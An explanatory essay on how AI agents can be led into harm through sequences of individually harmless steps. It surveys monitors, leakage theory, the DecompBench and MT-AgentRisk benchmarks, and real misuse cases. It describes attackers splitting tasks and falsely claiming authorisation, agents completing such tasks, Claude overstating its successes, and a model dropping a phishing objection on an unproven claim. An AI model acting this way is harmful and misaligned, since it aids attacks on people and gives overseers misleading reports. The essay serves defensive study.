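# When an AI agent should refuse steps whose combined effect is harmful

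## What does it mean for harmless steps to add up to harm?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, calling tools such as a browser, a database or a code runner. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes the model as reading the conversation so far and writing either text or a tool call. The tool's output is added to the conversation, and the model continues from there. People use agents to repair software, answer mail and make bookings, and they often hand the work over in pieces. An agent may therefore see a small part of a job without being told what the job is for. This is usually fine, but it becomes a problem when every piece is harmless and the finished job does serious damage.

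Aggregate harm is harm that several steps cause together but none causes alone. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, uses the term "sequentially contextual harm." The security survey *SoK* (2026) treats it as a problem common to many attacks on groups of agents, in which the harmful meaning may emerge only after several steps that each looked acceptable where they happened.

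### Agents, orchestrators and monitors

A step is one request or subtask that an agent receives as part of something larger. A session is one continuous conversation or run, whose history the agent can read. The orchestrator holds the overall goal and hands out the steps. It can be a person typing requests or a program, including another agent. Programs increasingly play this role. For example, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes how agents in products such as Claude Code, a programming tool, pass some of their work to "subagents", further copies of the model that work in parallel on different parts of a task. Subagents routinely receive narrow tasks with little explanation, so such a task is no sign of bad intent.

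Developers usually defend against harmful requests in two ways. They train the model to refuse, which means openly declining all or part of a task, and they add a monitor, a separate system that reads the agent's work and can flag or stop it. A standard monitor judges only the current session, while a stateful monitor also uses evidence from earlier steps, sessions or accounts. Either defence can be too strict as well as too lax. An agent over-refuses when it declines a legitimate task, and a monitor raises a false alarm when it flags harmless work.

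A good monitor has high recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and a low false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Suppose a monitor reads 1,010 sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and flags 8 of the harmful ones and 50 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 80% (8 out of 10) and its false-positive rate is 5% (50 out of 1,000). Even at these rates, 50 of the 58 flagged sessions are harmless. That proportion can easily be higher in real traffic, where misuse is rare. This is why Pramod and colleagues cap the false-positive rate (at 10% in their tests) and then measure how much recall a monitor reaches under that cap. A score that combined the two would depend on how many harmful cases the testers happened to include.

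### The stalker's look-ups and their benign twin

Suppose someone asks an agent for several public facts about a private person, one at a time. Together, these facts show where that person is likely to be at each hour of an ordinary day. If the requester is a stalker, the agent has helped to find a victim, even though no single look-up would have been enough.

Now suppose the person being looked up is worried about a stalker and has asked a safety adviser to find out how much a stranger could piece together. The adviser gives the agent the same look-ups in the same order and gets the same answers, but this time the result protects the person. The adviser's sequence is the benign twin of the stalker's. A benign twin is a harmless sequence that resembles a harmful one, and testers use it to measure false alarms. An agent that refused both sequences would be safe but useless to the adviser.

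Lawyers have dealt with this kind of combined harm in stalking cases for some time. *Stalking Protection Orders* (2024), the statutory guidance for police in England and Wales, warns that risk can arise from acts that "may appear in themselves harmless", such as sending unwanted flowers. Prosecutors there look for a "course of conduct" on at least two occasions. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Stalking or Harassment* guidance, they need not prove a motive or show that the incidents resemble each other. But the incidents must be connected closely enough in type and context to count as one pattern, and a few incidents far apart in time make a weak case.

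American courts have faced a similar question about police surveillance. Orin Kerr's *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* explains that courts traditionally examine each police action separately, and if none was a search, the constitutional limit on searches does not apply. Under the "mosaic theory", which a federal appeals court introduced in *United States v. Maynard*, a court can treat the whole sequence as a search even if no single action was one. Anyone who designs a monitor has to make much the same choice between judging each step and judging the whole sequence.

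Privacy scholars call the underlying effect aggregation. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* reproduces the legal scholar Daniel Solove's definition, in which pieces of data that reveal little individually "begin to form a portrait of a person" when combined. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, argues that search by agents has made it drastically easier for both legitimate users and cyberstalkers to gather and analyse public information about someone. By its count, only 0.2% of published work addresses this risk.

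The legal comparison is limited because a criminal court judges a pattern after the fact, with the victim's evidence, while an agent has to decide as the pattern is still forming, and the person whose day it is reconstructing is not in the conversation.

### The condition in symbols

A decomposition attack is the deliberate splitting of a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Pramod and colleagues write h for the harmful goal and q₁, …, qₖ for the steps, and require that

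q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The sign ⊨, which logicians read as "entails", means here that the requests on the left are enough to accomplish the goal on the right, and ⊭ means that the request on the left is not enough. In the stalking example, the goal h is to give the stalker a timetable of the victim's day, and no single look-up achieves that.

The same condition has a second form, from the point of view of somebody reading along. If mₜ is the latest message and τₜ₋₁ is everything before it, then

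P(h | mₜ) ≈ 0, but P(h | τₜ₋₁, mₜ) → 1.

Someone who reads only the newest message has almost no reason to suspect harm, while someone who reads the whole history can become nearly certain of it. In the stalking example, the whole history raises the probability of harm but doesn't settle the matter, because the adviser's session and the stalker's can match word for word. The history may show that somebody's timetable is being compiled without showing who wants it or why.

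The condition also allows steps that are harmful in some smaller way, as long as no single step achieves h. Pramod and colleagues note that an agent working through a decomposition typically commits lesser harms, such as getting at someone's credentials, several steps before the end. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) sets a stricter standard for its test tasks. The whole task must be harmful from the outset and must need a chain of dependent steps, each of which is benign in isolation. A weak model without safety training must also be unable to do the whole task, since otherwise an attacker would have no reason to split it. Under the looser condition, a monitor that catches a sequence may have caught only one harmful step, which is much easier than recognising a pattern.

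The harm window is the stretch from an agent's first harmful commitment to the moment it carries out the harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues place both ends in the agent's own messages and tool calls, because a user's request does nothing until the agent acts on it. A flag before the window interrupts a session in which the agent has done no harm yet, while a flag after it comes too late to prevent the harm, as when data has already been sent out. When each step is harmless on its own, as in the stalking example, the window is probably very short, because the agent commits to nothing harmful until the look-up that completes the timetable.

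### Who can see the whole

A sequence of steps can only look suspicious to someone who can read enough of it. Four situations differ on this point.

| Where the steps go | Does anyone intend the harm? | Who could read all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One session | Yes | The agent, and any monitor that reads the full session |
| Several sessions of one account | Yes | The company that runs the agent, if it keeps records by account |
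| Several accounts, or several companies' models | Yes | One company, if it links its own accounts; across companies, often only the orchestrator |
| Several agents in one workplace | No | The employer, if it pools its agents' records |

Within one session, the agent has the full history, so if it misses the pattern, it has failed to connect things it had already read. A monitor can be less able to detect the pattern than the agent if it is designed to score each message separately, because it then evaluates each look-up in isolation.

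An agent normally starts a new session with no record of earlier ones, so connecting steps across sessions becomes the company's job. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assume a defender who can track a user's activity under a stable account. The defender stores past queries and answers, assesses them together, and blocks the user if they point to misuse. In one of the paper's examples, people applying for remote jobs under false identities got a model's help throughout the application, and no single request revealed the fraud. This defense depends on the user keeping the same account, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts.

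Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, study misuse spread over many accounts, where only the orchestrator has the full goal, much as in the 2025 espionage campaign that misused Claude Code. A monitor that scores one session at a time cannot detect this, however accurate it is, because the rest of the evidence is in other sessions. A company can try to link its own accounts, but not when the remaining steps go to a competitor's model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, had already concluded that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without producing a malicious output.

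*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical argument. Agents can carry out a dangerous computation in pieces even though none of them was asked for the whole. A monitor with access to every agent's context would remove the difficulty that this splitting creates, but the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety mechanisms. Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the orchestrator's record, which contains every step. This works if the orchestrator is one of the deployer's agents, but the deployer cannot read the record if the orchestrator is a stranger's program.

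A workplace can produce aggregate harm without an attacker. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) models a group of agents, each with its own task and resources. An agent that wants a change to something it does not own is supposed to go through a reviewer, but it can ask the owner for a favour instead. The owner has permission to make the change, so no access rule stops it, and the review never happens. By default, the agents do not know which favours cause harm.

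Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, give unintended harm a condition that closely parallels the one for attacks. I is the user's instruction and o₁, …, oₙ are the screens the agent reads on the way:

harm(I) = false, harm(oᵢ) = false for every i, and harm(I, o₁, …, oₙ) = true.

In one example, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C. The client's record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and includes advice to avoid water above 38 °C. Every page is truthful and nobody is hiding anything. An action counts as harmful here if a careful human reader would judge it harmful to the person it is for. Readers seem to agree on these judgements. In 144 judgements on a sample of the harmful tasks, two annotators never chose to go ahead as asked, and they accepted the matching harmless tasks in 71 of 72 cases.

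Those twins are easier to tell apart than the stalker and the adviser. In SEAM, the twin changes only the tub's temperature, to 32 °C, and an agent can find that on a page it opens. The stalker and the adviser differ in their purpose, which may not appear on any page. But SEAM lets a single agent read everything. In an office where one agent looks after client records and another makes the bookings, neither might ever have both facts.

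### How prompt injection differs

In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from a web page, an email or some other tool result, and the agent follows it as though the user had sent it. For example, a user asks for train times, and the agent opens a page containing an instruction to send the user's home address to a stranger. Because the user did not intend this, *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies prompt injection as harm with a benign operator. It holds the operator's account responsible for the session but identifies the outsider who wrote the instruction as the proximate cause.

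In a decomposition attack, the harmful goal belongs to the user or to whatever orchestrator stands in the user's place. The available evidence also differs. An injected instruction of the kind that Pramod and colleagues test arrives whole in one tool result, so a careful reader of that message could in principle catch it. The agent then has to decide whether the instruction has any authority. The stalker's look-ups raise no such doubt because the user asked for them, but the agent has no indication of what they are for.

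## Can harm be recognised from one step alone?

Harm can sometimes be recognised from one step alone, because the user states a harmful purpose or asks for something that has hardly any innocent use. Neither is true of the stalker's look-ups. Several computer scientists have argued that such cases are unavoidable, and that any defence that checks one answer at a time will let some harm through, however accurate it is. They developed the argument for chatbots, so most of the evidence concerns answers to questions, but an agent's tool call can play the same role as an answer.

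### Permitted parts and a forbidden whole

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give the argument in a general form. They describe a content filter as a function that receives one piece of text. P is the set of texts that the provider permits. If a text belongs to P, the filter passes it on unchanged, and otherwise it substitutes something permitted, such as an apology. Now let w be a forbidden text that somebody can build from permitted parts:

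w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ}), with every eᵢ in P.

S is the structure, or the knowledge of how the parts fit together. The filter checks each part and correctly passes it, but it never receives w, because the user assembles w elsewhere. A more accurate filter would not help, since this one has made no mistake. The paper credits Isaac Asimov with finding much the same loophole in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Several of his robots each do something that seems innocent to them, but their combined actions poison someone.

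Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security rather than machine learning, where the usual response is to train a better detector. Security engineers often face problems they cannot fully solve, so they limit the damage by controlling access and monitoring use. A provider could guarantee that no combination of steps is harmful by allowing only pre-approved inputs and outputs and checking every combination of them. But the model would then be little more than a large lookup table, and the checking could require unreasonable resources.

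The argument needs the strong assumption, acknowledged in the paper, that the user knows S and which parts to ask for. For example, any useful model may output the letters of the alphabet, and every forbidden text is made of those letters, but a person who knew how to arrange them into a forbidden text would already have the text. The danger therefore depends on how much the answers add to what the user already had, not on whether permitted parts can make up a forbidden whole.

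The paper also makes an argument about single texts that haven't been split into steps. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but the long struggle to detect malware suggests that the difficulty is real. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) finds, under standard cryptographic assumptions, large computational barriers to filtering prompts or outputs from outside the model, and argues that judgement cannot be separated from intelligence. If that is right, the agent has to do some of the judging itself, but it can still judge only the steps it receives.

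### Measuring what an answer gives away

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, try to measure how much a model's answers add to what an attacker knows. They distinguish a "security adversary", who wants the model to produce a forbidden text and either gets it or doesn't, from an "inferential adversary", who wants to learn something and can learn it from answers that are all permitted. By their definition, an answer leaks if it makes the attacker more confident of the correct answer to a forbidden question.

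Let q be the forbidden question, a∗ its correct answer and h everything the attacker has gathered from the model. The attacker gives a∗ the probability p(a∗|q) beforehand and p(a∗|h, q) afterwards. The paper defines "impermissible information leakage" as

IIL = p(a∗|h, q) · log [ p(a∗|h, q) / p(a∗|q) ].

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become. On its own, it would be the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold, even though the attacker in the second case still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by the final probability corrects for this. With natural logarithms, the first rise then scores about 1.98 and the second about 0.02.

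To test the measure, the researchers took multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They kept 744 questions that triggered safety filters when asked directly. A small model acted as the attacker and could query a larger, filtered model at most six times per question. Decomposition attacks leaked more on average than a standard jailbreak, which tries to get past a model's safeguards directly, and they triggered the filters less often. The advantage held even against a model the researchers had put through "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge.

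Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) reported averages from a smaller set of tests in an earlier version of the paper. With one attacking model, leakage on the biology questions was 0.95 for decomposition and 0.43 for the jailbreak. On chemistry, the same model's figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These tests measure whether a small model picks the right option more often, which is very different from measuring harm. Domain experts did not consider the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous. Decomposition also failed in many cases, often because a subquestion left out context that the larger model needed. Some questions probably can't be usefully decomposed, because they ask for a single fact that nobody could work out by reasoning. For those, checking the individual question has a good chance of working.

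### What a limit on leakage costs

In the 2025 paper, a defence is a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism if the expected leakage over k queries is at most ε. This bound must hold for the worst choice of queries and for any attacker whose prior beliefs fall within a stated range.

Suppose a provider can hold each single answer to ε but cannot connect one conversation with the next. The paper proves that the total is then limited by

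sup I_A(p_adv(·|q); Hᵏ) ≤ kε + Σⱼ₌₂ᵏ I_A((qⱼ, aⱼ); Hʲ⁻¹ | p_adv(·|q)).

The left side is the worst-case expected leakage towards the forbidden answers A after k queries. Hᵏ stands for the accumulated queries and answers, and p_adv for what the attacker believed at the start. The first term on the right adds up the individual limits. The remaining sum accounts for dependence between answers, and it is zero if the answers are deterministic or independent of each other given the attacker's starting beliefs. In that simple case, a provider can guarantee a total leakage of at most 1 over 50 queries by limiting each answer to 0.02. Fifty answers that each leak 0.1 could leak five times the permitted total, although each would look harmless by itself.

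The paper's main result is about what such limits do to honest users. It assumes that an honest user benefits only by gaining information about some question x∗. It also assumes a known set Q of forbidden questions, with their dangerous answers, and a known collection Φ of beliefs that attackers might start from. The defence holds the leakage from one answer to ε. If Y is the answer that the defence returns to a query x, then

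I(p_usr(·|x∗); (x, Y)) ≤ ε + inf [ H(p_usr(·|x∗) | p_adv(·|q)) + I_Aᶜ(p_adv(·|q); (x, Y)) ],

where "inf" takes the lowest value over all q in Q and all p_adv in Φ. The left side is what the honest user learns. H is the part of the user's question that the forbidden knowledge leaves open. The last term measures how far the answer makes an attacker more confident of conclusions outside the dangerous set.

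An honest user can learn a lot only if the knowledge she wants is not part of the harmful knowledge, or if the answer moves attackers towards harmless conclusions. Neither condition holds for the safety adviser from the earlier example. She wants the same timetable as the stalker, so H is zero, and look-ups that reveal the timetable do not make a stalker surer of anything harmless. A defence that limits the stalker to ε therefore limits the adviser to ε as well. A student whose question has little to do with anything in Q can still learn a good deal.

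The 2024 version also analyses a defence that returns the model's real answer with probability t and an empty reply otherwise. To keep leakage within the limit ε, t must be ε divided by the largest leakage a single answer could cause, or 1 if that is smaller. Expected usefulness falls in the same proportion. For example, if the largest possible leakage is 2 and ε is 0.1, users get a real answer 5% of the time. A provider who could tell which queries were risky could use the defence only on those and answer the rest normally, but identifying the risky queries is the original problem.

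This would be hard to run as a working control. A provider would need to know Q and Φ and find the worst case among all possible sets of queries, which the paper describes as increasingly hard because of the number of combinations. I_A and ε are more useful for seeing who is made worse off by caution. Privacy researchers ran into the same aggregation problem when removing names from datasets failed to hide who was in them. They responded with differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to data or answers to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result.

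### Safe models in combination

Jones and colleagues studied attackers who can query several models instead of just one. They call a model safe with respect to a malicious task if it fails to accomplish that task by itself, which is roughly how developers test models before release. They then compared what pairs of models accomplished together with what each model accomplished alone.

| Task | Test cases | Better model of the pair, alone | The pair together |
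| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code with a deliberate security flaw | 300 | about 3% | 43% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | 100 | 2% | 30% |
| Malicious hacking scripts | 130 | 11% | 22% |

A fourth task was to write tweets that would lower people's opinion of a politician. The two models together did better than either alone, and their advantage grew from 5% to 33% when the tweets had to persuade two people at once. GPT-4 simulated these people from the posts of accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation, so the result is weak evidence about real persuasion.

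The refusals themselves worked, with the two stronger Claude models refusing at least 96% of the time on the hacking scripts. Splitting the work also usually achieved little when one model did all of it. In Jones and colleagues' code test, it raised Llama 2 70B's success rate from 2% to 3% and lowered Mistral 7B's from 24% to 17%. Claude 3 Haiku was an exception, rising from 4% to 11% on the hacking scripts. Most of the gain therefore came from combining models with different strengths, but it was uneven. On the code test, Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time alone and between 24% and 31% with a partner.

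In these tests, part of the task was openly harmful, and the safeguarded model did not work on that part. The tests are good evidence that harmless help from a safeguarded model can make a harmful task succeed, but they don't show that harmless steps alone would have been enough.

The study used Claude 3, Llama 2, early Mistral models, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion v1.5, all released before mid-2024. A language model wrote the code and script tasks, and GPT-4 judged the results. The researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. Success mostly rose with the ability of both models in a pair, so the researchers expect the risk to grow. But newer models may also decline more of the steps, and it is unclear from these results which effect is larger. A follow-up, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), also finds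 that combining safeguarded and open models can be dangerous.

### How far the argument reaches

One reply is that individual steps usually show more signs of harm than the theory assumes. In the 2024 leakage tests, filters raised 0.34 flags per decomposition attack on the biology questions with one attacking model and 0.03 with another, where an attack typically consisted of six queries. The filters therefore missed most of the subquestions, but somebody who attacked repeatedly would accumulate flags. How useful those flags are depends on how often the same filters flag ordinary questions, which the comparison with jailbreaks does not measure.

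Weak traces can add up. Suppose each of ten steps is 1.5 times as common in harmful work as in innocent work, and the steps are independent. Together they are about 58 times as common in harmful work. If one user in 10,000 has the harmful goal, the probability of harm rises from 0.01% to about 0.6%. That might justify a closer look but hardly a refusal, and someone has to keep the evidence from all ten steps to reach that figure. If the harmful work has a perfect benign twin, the steps are by definition equally common in both, so they provide no evidence of harm.

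A second reply is that no limit is perfect, but an imperfect one can still be useful. *Bits Leaked per Query* supports this with a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. An attacker who will tolerate an error of δ needs at least log(1/δ)/I queries, where I is the information that each answer reveals about the target. For an error of 1%, that is at least 67 queries if each answer leaks a tenth of a bit, and at least 665 if each leaks a hundredth. The paper's experiments covered jailbreaks and two other attacks, but not decomposition, so the formula is only a guide here. Still, partial limits can slow an attacker down and give a monitor more chances to notice something. The research organisation FAR.AI takes a similar approach in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares safeguards by what it costs to defeat them.

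The theorists partly agree. In a 2024 revision of the first paper, *Position: Fundamental Limitations of LLM Censorship Necessitate New Approaches*, they acknowledge that they studied worst cases and that demanding verifiable safety may be "overly conservative". They do not extend this concession to combining permitted answers, which they think attackers could do reliably. They also note that the AI safety community has not clearly decided whether it wants guarantees or would accept good test results. Much of the disagreement is about which standard to apply, because an impossibility proof refutes a promise that no harm will ever get through but is a much weaker objection to a provider's claim to stop most of it.

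Harm also takes more than information. An attacker may need equipment, money, practical skill and a victim within reach, and a leakage score measures none of these. The requirement to know S also limits who can do harm, since it rules out people who don't know what to ask for, though the 2023 paper acknowledges that a user might learn S from the model itself. This reply is strongest for weapons, where the laboratory work is hard. It is weaker for agents, because an agent supplies labour as well as knowledge; the stalker, for example, needs almost no skill once the timetable exists.

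### Claims about answers and claims about systems

Some of these results are about a single answer. A filter can judge, with some errors, whether one text is permitted, and a researcher can estimate how much information one answer leaks. Both judgements are useful because some steps reveal their purpose and some harmful questions cannot be split into smaller ones.

Whether a defence is sufficient depends on how many answers the attacker can collect, what else the attacker knows and which other models are available. A provider therefore cannot show that a defence is sufficient by testing one model's refusals, even if that model refuses every harmful request in the test. Jones and colleagues propose treating safety as a property of the whole ecosystem of models. They rejected defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce malicious outputs, because that definition is both too strict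 and too loose. A spell-checker would count as unsafe because it corrects harmful text without refusing, while a powerful new model could count as safe even if it made existing open models far more dangerous. They also say developers should re-evaluate a model for as long as it stays in use, since each new release creates new combinations.

Detecting the combined harm is hard for one company because attackers can run open models on their own machines, so the provider of the safeguarded model may see only the harmless queries. Jones and colleagues suggest adding defences where the harm would appear. For example, a site that hosts code could scan uploads for security flaws. Such checks are expensive, need many organisations to adopt them, and miss harm that involves no upload.

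## Do today's agents notice when a harmful task arrives in parts?

In published tests, agents mostly don't notice when a harmful task arrives in parts. In one test, leading agents refused about nine in ten harmful tasks when they received the whole task, but roughly one in ten when somebody split it first. That test also erased the agents' memory between steps, so it is a weaker measure of their judgement than it looks. Records of real attacks make the answer less clear still, because many attackers got what they wanted simply by claiming to have permission.

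### The same tasks, whole and split

Kothamasu and colleagues built a benchmark called DecompBench to measure how much splitting a task changes what agents do. It has 253 harmful tasks in eight categories. Financial crime and tampering with audit records make up nearly half of them, and the rest include data theft, software sabotage and harassment of individuals. The agents work with common office systems, such as databases, chat and file storage, and most tasks need more than one.

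Earlier tests often reused harmful requests that other researchers had written for different purposes. Splitting those requests can leave a piece that is still plainly harmful, or a step no real attacker would take. Kothamasu and colleagues therefore designed their tasks from the start to be split. To meet and check the four criteria described earlier, they wrote 101 templates by hand, none of which can be completed in a single step, and read every finished task to confirm it was coherent and matched its harmful goal. They ran the individual steps through three guard models, which are language models that label text as safe or unsafe. They also gave all 253 whole tasks to a small Llama model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. It completed none, so the tasks were hard enough to give an attacker a reason to split them.

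Three guard models checked the steps one at a time, without seeing the task each step came from or the steps around it. On average, the models labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the steps as benign. Human labels on a sample of 150 steps matched the guard models' labels 94.7% to 98.7% of the time, depending on the model.

A guard model flagged only about 3% of the steps, so nearly all of them look harmless. But the average task had six steps, and if the flagged steps fell at random, about one task in six would contain at least one (1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%). The true share is probably lower, because suspicious-looking steps are likely to cluster in the same tasks.

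The researchers gave the tasks to seven agents. Six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, behaved similarly. The seventh, a small open-weight model called Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused much less to begin with.

| | Six agents | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused, whole task | 88.3–96.4% | 23.8% |
| Refused, split task | 5.5–16.6% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, whole task | at most 2.8% | 15.7% |
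| Fully completed, split task | 42.7–68.3% | 32.0% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any one of its steps, so in some of the remaining refusals the agent may have reacted to a single suspicious-looking step without having worked out the plan. The 17% estimated above would be roughly enough to account for all of these refusals.

The completion figures look reliable. The researchers scored each task by checking what had changed in the systems afterwards, such as whether a database now contained a particular record. Fixed rules alone settled about three quarters of these checks. GPT-4o helped judge the rest, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 91% of a sample. The researchers ran the smaller models three times and found little variation, but ran the larger ones only once to save money.

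When an agent failed to finish a split task, it had usually tried and made a mistake. Refusals accounted for between 2.8% and 32.1% of the unfinished tasks, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 finished fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed this to overthinking rather than better judgement.

### What the agents could have noticed

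Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation history after every step to imitate attackers who spread their steps over different accounts. An agent working on the fifth step therefore had no record of the first four. If the fifth step is benign by itself, going ahead is reasonable, and it is what a legitimate user would want. The low refusal rate thus reflects missing information as much as poor judgement.

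The paper concludes that current safeguards "fail to reliably reason over cumulative intent across multiple subtasks". This is too strong, because the agents in the experiment had almost no information about earlier subtasks to reason over. Earlier steps did leave changes in files and databases, which an agent might have found if it had looked around. But how agents handle evidence they could read but haven't is a separate question, discussed later.

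The result shows that a developer who relies only on the model's refusals gets little protection against someone who can keep the steps apart. This holds whether the agents lacked judgement or information.

DecompBench also can't show how often the agents should have refused. All of its tasks are harmful, so an agent that declined every unexplained request could get a perfect score, even though it would be useless as a subagent.

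Splitting a task makes it easier as well as less suspicious, so fewer refusals may not explain all of the rise in completed tasks. Qwen completed 15.7% of the whole tasks and refused 23.8%, so it succeeded on about 21% of those it didn't refuse. If splitting had only removed most of its refusals, and the tasks it used to refuse were no harder than the others, it would have completed about 20% of the split tasks. It completed 32%, so most of the gain probably came from the smaller size of the jobs. This rough estimate isn't possible for the other six agents, which refused nearly everything when the task was whole.

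### When the history is in the conversation

MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that Xu Li and colleagues published in 2026, comes closer to testing judgement. It takes harmful tasks from existing benchmarks and spreads each one over several turns of a single conversation. By the last turn, the agent can see the earlier requests and its own earlier actions.

Agents still often carry out harmful tasks that arrive in parts. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested six models on the MT-AgentRisk benchmark and found that attacks succeeded 84% of the time on average. With ToolShield, a defence that Li and colleagues released with the benchmark, the rate fell to 55%. ToolShield explores the agent's tools in advance, draws safety lessons from what it finds and adds them to the agent's context as fixed guidelines.

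This is better evidence of poor judgement than anything in DecompBench. The guidelines gave the agents no information about the user or the user's aims, yet they prevented about a third of the successful attacks. In those cases, the agents must already have had enough information to stop but failed to act on it. A utility score of 91% suggests that the agents still did most of their ordinary work, so the guidelines probably didn't just make them more cautious about everything. The paper's own monitor, DART, which reads the agent's internal states, reduced the attack rate to 25% with a utility score of 85%.

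Kothamasu and colleagues compared the two benchmarks using three agents.

| | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-AgentRisk (history kept) | 20.3–54.5% | 7.4–24.4% |
| DecompBench (history cleared) | 23.9–90.4% | 1.8–6.2% |

Agents refused split tasks more often in MT-AgentRisk, where they could see the history, than in the main DecompBench experiments, where they couldn't. Seeing the history may have helped, but Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that the steps in MT-AgentRisk are less innocuous than those in DecompBench. Both explanations could be true, and the comparison can't separate them because the benchmarks differ in their tasks, their steps and the agents' access to history.
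Running the same steps with and without the history would show whether it helps, but the main DecompBench experiments didn't do this.

The two agents that refused most in DecompBench also refused far fewer of the whole tasks in MT-AgentRisk. An agent that accepts a task stated openly is unlikely to refuse it in pieces, so part of the failure on MT-AgentRisk may have little to do with splitting.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

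In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to the company's shorter account, people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

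The attackers split the work into tasks that, in Anthropic's words, each "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and withheld the larger purpose. They also falsely told Claude that it was helping with defensive security testing. Splitting the work hides what a step is for, while a false claim of authorisation gives an innocent reason for a step that looks bad.

The false claim may have mattered more than the word "innocent" suggests. Anthropic reports that Claude collected passwords from the organisations' networks and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Those steps don't seem harmless, though a hired security tester might do some of the same things. Claude also kept its working context across sessions over several days, so at least some of the agents knew much more than an agent in DecompBench does. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each deception contributed,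 and the company may not be able to either.

Anthropic says the attack's "sustained nature" eventually triggered detection. At the attack's peak, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first published the rate as thousands per second and corrected it the next day.) Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the affected organisations.

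So Anthropic, which could look across accounts and over time, detected the plan, and the report doesn't describe any agent recognising it. By then, the group had already got into some of its targets. The company responded by improving its detection of cyber misuse and starting work on systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

Outside experts questioned parts of this account. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, noted that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's computers) that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. He also found the basic claim unsurprising, since many tasks in a break-in resemble the programming people already do with Claude Code. He suggested that the low success rate might be due to Claude's tendency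 to report successes it hadn't had, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports similar doubts about how autonomous the operation was.

These objections mostly concern how much of the work Claude did and how well. They don't dispute the claim about splitting, but that claim also depends on Anthropic's word, because Anthropic holds the records. When Murray asked Claude Code for a program he could use for hacking, it "bluntly refused". This single test proves little, though it is consistent with the DecompBench finding that agents are good at refusing openly harmful requests.

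### What attackers' own logs contain

In August 2026, Cisco's security research group Talos published a study based on attackers' prompt logs, the records of requests and replies that AI coding tools save on a user's machine. The logs cover more than one company's models, and unlike Anthropic, Talos was not investigating misuse of its own product.

Talos found that attackers had split risky work over several sessions and files, and that this worked. But it was only one of several methods, and much of the time the attackers didn't need it. One of the most common methods was to claim to own the system they were attacking, and the model often required no proof.

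In the clearest case of splitting, the operators divided their work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected. These agents were in much the same position as those in DecompBench, where no single agent had the information it needed.

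In other cases the agent did have the information. One model was helping to build a system that sent bulk email to addresses from unrelated companies. It correctly objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the messages close to phishing. The operator then claimed, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to former users of its own site. The names of the address lists contradicted this claim, but the model came up with an innocent explanation for them and dropped its objection.

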